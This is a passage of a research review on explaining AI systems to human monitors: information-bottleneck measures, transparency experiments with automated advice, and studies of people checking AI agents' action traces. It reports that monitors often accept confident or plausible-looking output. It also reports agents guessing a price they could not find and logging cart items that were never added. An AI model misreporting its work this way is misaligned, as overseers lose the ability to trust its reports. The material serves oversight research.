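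*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) argues that there is a trade-off among the complexity of the environment, the AI's performance, the complete faithfulness of its explanations and how easily people can interpret them. Designers of a capable system that works in a complex environment therefore have to choose what its explanations leave out.

### The information bottleneck

Information theory offers a way to make that choice. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, applied it to explanations of reward functions. A reward function gives a score to every situation that an autonomous agent might be in, and the agent acts to collect the highest total. Listing every score would be tedious, so the researchers grouped situations together and gave each group one score. The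 information bottleneck is a method for choosing the groups. It looks for the grouping that will

maximise I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

where

- X is the full description of the situation, such as the exact square a robot is on;
- Y is what the person needs to predict, here the reward;
- Z is the simplified description that the person sees, such as "northern squares";
- I is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another;
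- β is the price of complexity, which the designer sets.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. I(Y;Z) is how many bits the simplified description reveals about the reward, which Sanneman and colleagues call informativeness. I(X;Z) is how many bits it reveals about the exact situation, which they call complexity. The method drops details that identify the situation more precisely without helping to predict the reward, because they add only to complexity. Raising β leads to fewer, broader groups.

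An invented example shows how this works and where it fails. A delivery robot is equally likely to be in any of four zones, where its risks of getting stuck are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. X is the zone, Y is the risk, and Z is the label shown to the human monitor. The monitor knows what each label means and guesses that the risk is the average for the zones the label covers.

| Label | Complexity, I(X;Z) | Information about risk, I(Y;Z) | Mean squared error |
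|---|---|---|---|
| Names the exact zone | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Like with like: 0.9 and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.0025 |
| Mixed: 0.9 and 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.1225 |
| No label | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.125 |

With like-with-like groups, the monitor guesses 0.85 or 0.15 and is always off by 0.05, which gives a squared error of 0.0025. With mixed groups, the monitor guesses 0.55 or 0.45 and is always off by 0.35. With no label, the monitor always guesses 0.5 and is off by 0.4 or 0.3.

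Both groupings use one bit, but the like-with-like grouping removes 98% of the error that remains when there is no label, while the mixed grouping removes only 2%. Choosing the right groups therefore matters as much as choosing how much to say. A designer who counted only bits or words would miss this difference.

The formula cannot distinguish them either, because it gives both groupings a value of 1 − β. Naming the exact zone scores highest if β is below 1, and showing nothing scores highest if β is above 1. The sensible grouping does not beat both for any β. This is because mutual information ignores how far apart the risks are, so confusing 0.9 with 0.8 counts the same as confusing 0.9 with 0.2.

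Sanneman and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring distortion instead of I(Y;Z). Distortion is the mean squared error of the best possible prediction of Y from Z (last column of the table), so large errors count disproportionately. A designer could add a penalty for each bit to the distortion. In the example, the like-with-like grouping then has the lowest total for any penalty between 0.0025 and 0.1225 per bit, and the mixed grouping never has the lowest total.

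### Testing the measure on people

Sanneman and colleagues ran two online experiments. They expected people to understand a reward function less well as distortion rose, and to report more workload as complexity rose.

In one study, participants saw a grid of 25 squares, each worth between −1 and +1. The values fell steadily with distance from the best square in an orderly version and followed no pattern in a random version. The explanation was a heat map that merged the squares into one to eight groups. To vary distortion separately from complexity, the researchers grouped squares by reward in some maps and by row or column in others. Grouping by row or column often put good and bad squares together, as in the mixed grouping above. Participants then ranked the squares, traced the most rewarding path from a start to a goal, and filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. Of the 51 people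 who completed the survey, the researchers excluded six, mainly for failing attention checks.

The other experiment used 122 colours in place of squares, and the reward for each depended on how much blue it contained. In the smooth version the reward rose with the blue value, and in the uneven version it jumped up and down. For the path task, participants collected coloured samples from a separate grid. Forty-seven people completed this survey, and the researchers excluded two.

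The table shows Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. Results listed without a p-value had p < 0.001.

| Task | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Orderly grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
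| Colours, uneven | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

Distortion predicted people's ranking scores in all four tasks, though this is less impressive than it looks, especially for the grids. A correlation of −0.97 mostly shows that people can read a heat map, because participants could rank the squares by copying the values off the map, and a map that merges good and bad squares makes a correct ranking impossible.

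The path scores are more relevant to oversight, because participants had to use what they had learned. The correlations with these scores were weaker in the grids and disappeared with the colours. Sanneman and colleagues suggest this happened because some people found the best path by luck, and because the heat map was not on the grid where participants had to trace the path, so they had to translate between the two. A monitor who reads an explanation in one window and acts in another faces the same difficulty.

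The evidence is weakest for the link between complexity and workload, which was significant in only one of the four tasks. Even the p-values for the colours may make the evidence look stronger than it is. With 45 participants, a correlation of 0.24 has a p-value of about 0.11 on an ordinary two-sided test, so the reported 0.06 appears to come from a one-sided test. When the researchers pooled the two versions of each experiment and allowed for differences between individuals, the link was significant for both grids and colours. The path scores for colours remained non-significant (p = 0.12).

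More information does not always increase workload, because a useful explanation can save people the effort of working something out. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of software that searches for good settings, participants rated mental demand and effort lower when they had explanations. Average mental demand fell from 64.3 to 56.8 with plain-language explanations, though practice could account for some of the fall if participants did the task without explanations first. Earlier studies of AI transparency had found increases, decreases and no change in workload, as Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge, and experiments on supervising automation have also had mixed results.

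The researchers suggest that a designer could decide how much workload is acceptable, find the corresponding complexity, and minimise distortion at that level. Minimising distortion at a given complexity is sensible, but the evidence on workload is too weak to convert a questionnaire score into a number of bits. The method also requires the true value of whatever the person has to predict. Sanneman and colleagues had the exact reward function, but the developers of the hospital program would need past scans with confirmed diagnoses, and the quality of those records would limit the quality of the groups.

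### What the monitor already knows

Neither mutual information nor distortion, as defined above, accounts for what the monitor already knows. Suppose the person watching the delivery robot already knows when it is in one of the two dangerous zones. The like-with-like label then adds nothing. The mixed label, which was almost useless before, is now the better one, because each mixed pair contains only one dangerous zone and so the label identifies the exact zone.

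In the philosophy paper *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025), Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she replies that she has just been in Rome. Her answer is good if Bob did not know about the trip, but poor if he did or if he knows that it rained in Rome all week. Harding and colleagues therefore define the goodness of an explanation as the listener's expected success after hearing it minus their expected success without it. Success depends on the decisions the listener faces, and an explanation that leads them to choose worse has negative goodness.

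The information measure changes accordingly from I(Y;Z) to I(Y;Z|K), the information that the explanation adds about Y for someone who already has the background knowledge K. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) describes an earlier proposal of this kind, in which Y is the system's prediction. In the robot example, I(Y;Z|K) is zero for the like-with-like label and one bit for the mixed label. In practice, K is hard to determine because monitors have different background knowledge and learn more on the job.

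Researchers can partly avoid the problem by measuring what people can do with and without an explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for explanations that language models give of their own answers, though other language models took the place of people. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts what the first would answer about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

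(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanation has removed nine of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 0.3. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, average scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Generated reasons can also be unfaithful. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

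This is close to a test of understanding, and it measures only what an explanation adds. It would suit monitors only if people made the predictions and the researcher reported the system's failures separately from its routine behaviour.

Another extension measures what the person takes in. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (2026) measures the share of the explanation that reached the user as I(A;U) ÷ H(A), where A is the set of importance scores the model gives to its inputs, U is the user's understanding of them, and H(A) is the total information in A. This ratio reflects losses that distortion misses, because distortion is calculated for a reader who makes the best possible use of the label. But a user who had memorised every importance score would get the maximum value, whether or not those scores mattered to any decision.

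### What the decision requires

Distortion also doesn't measure how much a more accurate prediction would improve decisions. The like-with-like label has a distortion of 0.0025 whatever the threshold for stopping the delivery robot. If stopping the robot is worthwhile whenever its risk exceeds 0.5, the label leads to the same decisions as naming the exact zone, so the second bit doesn't help. If stopping is so disruptive that it is worthwhile only above 0.88, a monitor with the label estimates the risk at 0.85 and never stops the robot, even in the zone where the risk is 0.9.

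Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation by how much it could improve a specified decision. They begin with an ideal decision-maker who makes perfect use of all available information. An explanation that a program computes from its input and output cannot help this decision-maker, because it adds no information. Such explanations can help real people only because people overlook information or fail to work out what it implies.

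Guo and colleagues separate three quantities:

- The theoretical value is how much better the ideal decision-maker would do with the details of each case than with only the overall odds. If it is small, no explanation can help much.
- The human-complementary value is how much of that improvement remains available after taking account of what people's own decisions already reflect.
- The behavioural value is how much people's decisions actually improve when they get the explanation, which requires an experiment.

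The human-complementary value comes closest to informativeness for a monitor. Guo and colleagues calculated it for two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, which they could already do well. The explanations contained almost no information that their own judgments missed. Consistent with this, the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

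In the other experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were poor at this, and the explanations could help them more. Heat maps that highlighted important words raised accuracy by 10 points, and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8. But heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points, and the intervals for the real and random maps overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the information in the highlights. Few experiments include this kind of control, and without it the heat maps would have seemed highly informative.

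Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without any explanation, then choosing explanations that supply the information their decisions lack. For the hospital program, radiologists would judge a set of its alarms unaided, to show which false ones they accept. If they already recognise the effects of patient movement, they would learn nothing new from the nine-word note, and the screen space would be better used for a fault they miss.

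## How much explanation helps operators who supervise automation

Most of the evidence on how much to tell an operator comes from military research on unmanned vehicles. In a typical experiment, a volunteer at a simulator directs several vehicles with the help of a software agent that recommends plans, some of them wrong. The researchers vary the agent's "transparency", which is how much the display reveals about what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Telling operators the agent's reasons usually helps them. Telling them still more has had mixed results, and often helps them accept good advice more than it helps them catch bad advice.

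### The three-level transparency model

Researchers often sort this information with the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. The model's three levels are based on Endsley's three steps of situation awareness.

| Level | What the operator learns | A display that shows it |
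|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions | A dashed line on a map marks a proposed route and turns solid once the operator confirms it |
| 2 | The agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered | Vehicle icons are larger if the vehicle can reach the target sooner, and fainter if it is poorly equipped for the task |
| 3 | What the agent expects to happen, how likely success is, and how uncertain the forecast is | A band around the projected path widens where the agent is less sure of it |

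The level 2 display lets an operator see at a glance why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle. That vehicle's icon is large because it would arrive first, but faint because it lacks the right equipment.

In Endsley's account, each level builds on the one before, but Chen, Procci and colleagues do not think a display always needs all three. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. The prompt to the Waymo agent in Austin did not include the likely result.

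Under the model, transparency should lower operators' trust when a display exposes an unreliable agent. It should also increase their workload, because they would have more to read, although the agent could partly offset this by doing some of the calculations.

The model classifies information but does not specify how much is enough. The three experiments described next don't separate its levels cleanly either. They start with basic information and add reasons and other details, so none tests showing only the action and its likely result.

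### Adding reasons and uncertainty

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to carry out missions with a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent offered two plans and recommended one. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Participants received this information in separate messages.

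At the lowest level, participants saw only the plans. The middle level added the agent's reasons, as text and as a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The highest level added information about uncertainty, using see-through wedges and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews this study and four other early ones. It reports that participants in this study accepted correct recommendations about 76% of the time when shown the plans alone, 87% with reasons, and 89% with reasons and uncertainty. The last two rates did not differ significantly. Neither workload nor response time rose with transparency, contrary to predictions based on the SAT model.

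### One line too many: the RoboLeader experiment

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) measured complacency by counting how often people accepted wrong advice. Sixty people, with an average age of 21, supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from command. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three missions, and six of them were wrong. Command sent participants messages saying whether a hazard on the map was real or had cleared, so an attentive person could catch the errors.

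One group of 20 saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The remaining 20 saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report.

| Average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
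| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust rating (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Usability rating (8 to 56) | 46.8 | 40.8 | 45.8 |

Giving people a short reason cut their acceptance of wrong suggestions by about two thirds. Of the eight people who accepted every wrong suggestion, six had seen no reasons. The group averages imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 without reasons and 2.2 with them, so the reasons helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, beyond any general increase in suspicion.

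Adding the age of the report undid most of this benefit. Wright and colleagues suggest both that the extra line overwhelmed people and that it was ambiguous. Ambiguity is the better explanation, because overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups and the people with the most information gave the lowest ratings for time pressure. Someone who reads that a report of fog is four hours old has to decide whether it still applies, and the display did not help with that.

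Of the three displays, the one whose users made the best decisions got the lowest ratings for usability and trust, so a designer who chose by questionnaire would have rejected it.

In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also showed people the hazards on the alternative route. With that information, reasons had little effect on how often people accepted wrong advice, and individual differences mattered more. This fits the idea that an explanation informs only people who don't already know its content, although the reasons in the first experiment did not describe the alternative route.

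Both experiments gave participants time to think. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but the simulation then paused until they had decided. The work was dull enough that three other recruits to the first experiment fell asleep during their sessions and were excluded.

### Two hundred missions with imperfect advice

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, collected far more decisions from each person. In their study, 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two unmanned vehicles within 25 seconds. The better vehicle depended on journey time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. How much each factor mattered varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could change the values. A program called the Recommender suggested one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. After each mission, participants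 learned whether the advice and their own decision had been correct.

For half of the missions, the display showed little beyond how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, with bar graphs of how it had adjusted the values. The graph lacked a rain symbol if the Recommender had left out rain, and showed the wrong number if it had miscalculated rain's effect. Participants could therefore find its mistakes by comparing the graph with the map. A tenth of the correct recommendations also contained a harmless mistake, so a discrepancy did not always mean that the recommendation was wrong.

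The table gives the effects of the fuller display in standard deviations (Cohen's d). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. There are two columns because some participants also saw the Recommender's confidence.

| Effect of the fuller display | Without confidence information | With confidence information |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting correct advice | 0.70 more | 0.57 more |
| Rejecting wrong advice | No significant change | No significant change |
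| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.39 higher | 0.32 higher |
| Bias towards accepting | 0.63 stronger | 0.45 stronger |
| Time for correct decisions | 0.42 faster | No significant change |
| Workload | 0.16 lower | 0.20 lower |

The fuller display made people faster and more accurate and slightly reduced their workload, probably because the graph did arithmetic they would otherwise have done themselves. But they caught no more of the Recommender's errors, even though the errors were now on the screen. This was probably because they used the graph's totals without checking how the Recommender had reached them.

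### Why confidence information changed behaviour but not results

The 67 students who received confidence information saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. In training, the researchers told them these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence. The labels appeared about equally often, so over 200 missions the "highly confident" advice contained about 10 errors and the "somewhat confident" advice about 40.

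The labels changed how readily participants accepted advice, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, participants rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice, took longer, and reported more workload. Overall, they did no better than the 64 people who saw no labels. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft explain that the effects of the two labels roughly cancelled out.

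The confidence label also could have improved few decisions. Even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so a person with no other evidence should have accepted the advice whichever label it had. The label could help only someone who had other evidence and was close to changing their mind.

To estimate how much the labels could help, suppose an operator has a sensitivity of 1.5 and always uses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. Without labels, the operator would catch about 25 of the 50 errors and wrongly reject about 10 correct recommendations. With labels, the operator would reject "somewhat confident" advice more readily and "highly confident" advice less readily, and would catch about 30 errors while wrongly rejecting the same number of correct recommendations. Accuracy would rise by only about two percentage points. Real people are unlikely to use the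 labels this well, and an experiment comparing groups of 67 and 64 people could easily miss such a small gain.

Confidence information has worked better where it separated good advice from bad more sharply. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast their results with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. High-confidence advice was right 89% of the time, and low-confidence advice only 25%. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many in the first group rejected all low-confidence advice, which was the right choice three times in four but also meant rejecting the advice that was correct.

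The format of the information probably matters less. Bartlett and McCarley tried numerical ratings, odds and percentages in a task about coloured dots, and none improved people's use of the advice. Graded alarms, which distinguish "potentially too high" from "too high", have helped people who were doing a second task at the same time. They have less time to check advice, so a cue about when to check may help them more.

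A confidence label can also do harm. The students were least likely to catch an error when the Recommender reported high confidence. If a system has no data on something, such as a patch of fog, its confidence score won't account for it, and the operator gets false reassurance when a check is most needed.

### Do operators catch more errors or just agree more?

The 2024 results support the objection that detailed explanations mainly persuade people to agree with the system. Accuracy then rises, but the monitor stops no more errors than before, as in the earlier worked example with the richer display.

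Other experiments had similar results. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, found that a fuller display made people more accurate but also more inclined to agree with the advice. Most of the benefit came from accepting correct advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency led people to reject wrong advice less often and reduced their sensitivity. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used a simulated task of avoiding collisions between ships. When the instructions explained which attributes the decision aid used, participants followed its advice more and performed better as a result.

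One reply is that sensitivity often rises as well. The students in the 2024 experiment became better at telling good advice from bad, so in principle they could have caught more errors by being more cautious. But it is hard to get people to do this. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants whose trust was inappropriate received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make their use of the advice more accurate.

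Designers could instead leave out the recommendation and show only the information behind it, so that operators have nothing to agree with. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) tested this with a similar vehicle task. Without recommendations, people were better at noticing when the system's information was inaccurate, but they made slower and less accurate decisions. The extra information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it. Removing the recommendation would therefore make sense only if undetected errors did much more harm than slower, less accurate decisions.

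The RoboLeader experiment is the best counterexample to the objection, because a short reason sharply increased the number of errors people caught. Two differences from the 2024 experiment may explain this. First, RoboLeader's reason was easy to check. People could compare "dense fog" with a message from command, while checking the Recommender meant going through its arithmetic. Second, a third of RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong, compared with a quarter of the Recommender's.

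An earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, summarised by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, provides some direct evidence that a system's reliability affects how much transparency helps. Participants knew how reliable the system would be in each block of missions. Greater transparency helped them reject wrong advice from the less reliable system, but not from the more reliable one. This is a problem for oversight, because organisations prefer to deploy reliable systems, and operators are least likely to examine the explanations those systems give.

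The objection therefore seems correct for reliable systems whose explanations take effort to check, but it is weaker when the explanation gives a fact that the operator can quickly check against independent evidence.

### Why the reviews disagree

Some of the reviews are more favourable to transparency than others. Bhaskara's review of five studies found that giving operators the automation's reasons generally improved performance, but that adding further information sometimes made it worse. Results for trust and usability were inconsistent. For example, information about uncertainty raised usability ratings in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues but lowered them in one by Stowers and colleagues.

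Later reviews were more positive. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite a 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues and a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues as evidence that transparency can improve accuracy without requiring more time or effort. The 2022 review covered 17 experiments and found a favourable trend, especially where people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. The effects varied with the task, the type of agent, and how well designers had integrated the information into the main display.

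Rajabiyazdi considered the existing narrative reviews inadequate and pooled ten studies statistically in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, but could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

These findings are compatible. Suppose that seven of ten equally weighted studies find that transparency has a benefit of 0.5 standard deviations, and three find a harm of 0.4. A narrative reviewer would see a favourable trend. The average benefit is 0.23, but the studies differ so much that its 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.54. A meta-analyst could not rule out an average of zero, but would not have shown that transparency is useless.

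The choice of measure also makes a large difference, even within one experiment. The RoboLeader results show how large:

| Comparison with no reason | Benefit measured by wrong suggestions accepted | Benefit measured by all correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | 1.14 | 0.66 |
| Reason and age of report | 0.26 | 0.22 |

These are again differences in standard deviations, calculated from the group averages. A reviewer could reasonably record a very large benefit by defining transparency as giving reasons and performance as avoiding wrong acceptances, or a small one by comparing the fullest display with the barest and counting all correct decisions.

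What a study tests also depends on the operator's task. An operator who has to accept or reject a plan can use a reason immediately. In one of the five studies in Bhaskara's review, operators only watched a robot and answered questions about it, so they had no such decision to improve. Reasons and predicted outcomes improved their situation awareness, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers added uncertainty.

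An average across all these displays and tasks is of little use to a designer because it treats every increase in transparency as the same. In the RoboLeader experiment, adding one line of text helped, but adding another hurt.

### From students to professional operators

Student volunteers may differ from professional operators in skill and motivation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft acknowledge this and cite four studies in which experts worked on more realistic tasks: supervising automated driving, flying aircraft, controlling a nuclear power plant and navigating ships. They read these studies as generally supporting the claim that transparency improves performance. The nuclear study, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) by Skraaning and Jamieson, used a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room.

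The expert studies also suggest some limits. Professional operators often supervise a system and step in when necessary, rather than judging one recommendation after another. Making a single automated component more transparent is fairly simple, but making a whole control room more transparent can change who does what and affect performance in unexpected ways. Based on the ship navigation study, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft advise particular care where decisions are urgent.

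Time pressure could make explanations more or less useful. A good display saves the operator work, as the bar graphs in the 2024 experiment seem to have done. But checking an explanation takes time, and a rushed operator may accept the advice without checking. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment on time pressure, the fuller display again increased both accuracy and the tendency to agree with the advice. The increased agreement is a concern for jobs like remote assistance for driverless cars, where agents answer within seconds.

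People also differ in how much they can take in. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), a more transparent display improved accuracy only for participants who were better at controlling their attention. Professional operators might benefit more than students if employers select for this ability, but they might benefit less at the end of a long shift, when their attention is worse than a selection test would indicate.

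*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found that operators who chose how much to see were no more accurate than those with a fixed level. People probably don't reliably choose the right amount, since RoboLeader's users gave their lowest ratings to the display that helped them most.

The finding that a short, relevant reason helps people judge a proposal is the most likely to carry over to professional work. The number of errors caught is much less likely to. The Recommender was wrong in one mission out of four and students learned the truth after each mission, whereas many professionals supervise systems that rarely fail and seldom find out about the errors they missed. To learn whether its operators would catch rare errors, an employer has to test them with rare errors during shifts of normal length.

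## Explaining the long action records of AI agents

So far, the monitor has judged one output at a time, such as a probability of bleeding or a suggested route. An AI agent carries out a whole task using tools such as a web browser. For example, someone might ask an agent how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. The agent has to find the prices, work out which ones apply and do the arithmetic. A mistake in any of these steps can make the final number wrong.

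Agents have more chances to make errors on long tasks. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined records of 96 web tasks, which averaged 12 steps. If each step has an independent 98% chance of being right and any mistake spoils the result, a 12-step task succeeds 78% of the time and a 60-step task 30% of the time.

Many steps also involve choices that the person never discussed with the agent. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that people delegate discretion to agents as well as action. The aquarium has separate prices for Washington State residents, and the question does not say where the family lives, so the agent has to make an assumption. The monitor therefore has to judge the agent's plan, assumptions and execution as well as its answer.

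The record of an agent's actions can be very long. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. In the web tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that a person needed only about 25% of the steps to trace how the agent had reached its answer. The rest were mostly abandoned searches, failed actions and routine navigation, but a monitor does not know in advance which steps to skip.

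### What a trace contains

An agent's trace is the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that it shows to its monitor. Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, is one example of a system that shows a trace (Mozannar, Bansal et al., 2025, *Magentic-UI*). The user types a task, and a coordinating program drafts a plan in ordinary sentences. Once the user has edited or accepted the plan, the program assigns each step to a specialised agent, such as one that operates a browser or writes code.

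One half of the screen shows the task, the plan, a description of each action under its step, and a summary of each group of actions. When the agent finishes a step, its actions collapse under a heading that the user can expand. The other half shows the live browser and stores screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. A final answer appears at the end.

In Magentic-UI, the user can pause the agent or take over the browser. The system also asks for approval before some actions, always before uploading a file but never before scrolling. Clicking a button may or may not be reversible, so a language model decides whether to ask for approval.

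The screenshots in a trace like this show what was in the browser, but much of the text is the agents' own description of what they did, which can differ from the screenshots.

### Full traces overwhelm people

In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington published *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues), which reports three studies of how well people check Magentic-UI's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The first study used the existing interface. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing a website's tuna appetizers, and doing the aquarium calculation.

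Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve aquarium calculations wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington. In the incorrect pizza order, the log listed three items as added when the cart held only two, and the participant believed the log.

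Nine of the twelve participants complained that the plans, reasoning and screenshots were verbose, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. This was a particular problem for people returning to a task after doing something else, which is how most participants wanted to use an agent. Some participants noticed a warning sign and ignored it, including one who saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

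These counts include cases where participants noticed a fault and accepted it, so they do not measure how often people missed errors. One participant, for example, was content with five of the six relevant recipes. The study also had no other display for comparison. It does show that a detailed trace does not ensure that people will find the errors in it.

People may not look for errors unless something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed other faults while remaining highly confident. In interviews before the experiment, one person admitted to not reading much of what an agent does "unless it is not working."

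### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tried three shorter displays. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, imagined they were returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say there was not enough information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. The full trace was always available.

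| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | The agent's main actions, joined by arrows | A short text that justifies the answer and links to screenshots | A checklist of what a correct answer requires, and a list of the agent's assumptions |
| Correct judgments of wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct judgments of right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |
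| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

The specification had the best results, but this is weak evidence that it is the best design. Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. People also spent longer on it and went back to the full trace more often (eight times, versus four for the flowchart and two for the citation), so extra effort may explain some of its advantage.

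Six participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. In the aquarium task, a flowchart might contain a box labelled "Find youth price", which would look the same whether the agent had found the price or guessed it. A specification could list the guess as an assumption. But some participants found the specification too detached from what the agent had done, and one ended up going through the whole trace.

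Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that a list of steps detailed enough to expose errors is overwhelming, but a summary of a sensible process can hide faults in how the agent carried it out.

But flowcharts can reveal some faults. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned finished runs into graphs whose boxes opened to show their input and output data. Twenty people checked runs with and without the graph. Their verdicts were correct in 15 of 23 sessions with it and 7 of 23 without it.

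The graph helped more with some faults than with others. In one task, the prompt had swapped the destinations of two groups of news articles, so the graph's arrows led to the wrong places. Five of six people judged this run correctly with the graph, compared with one of six without it. In another task, the agent had accepted a fictional location as being in Europe. Three of six people judged that run correctly with the graph, compared with two of six without it. A graph can show that a step is missing or leads to the wrong place, but not that the agent made a bad judgment within a step.

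Every run in this experiment contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The graph may therefore have made people more suspicious as well as more perceptive. People using the graph also needed other evidence. Across both conditions, people who compared different sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Those who checked only the output were right in one of ten sessions, and those who checked only the graph were wrong in both of two.

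### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it led to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with an ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

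The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, in standard deviations. For example, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
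| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Across all answers, the new interface saved only 12 seconds (g = −0.29). The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface because they wrongly rejected no correct answers, compared with two when using the ordinary trace.

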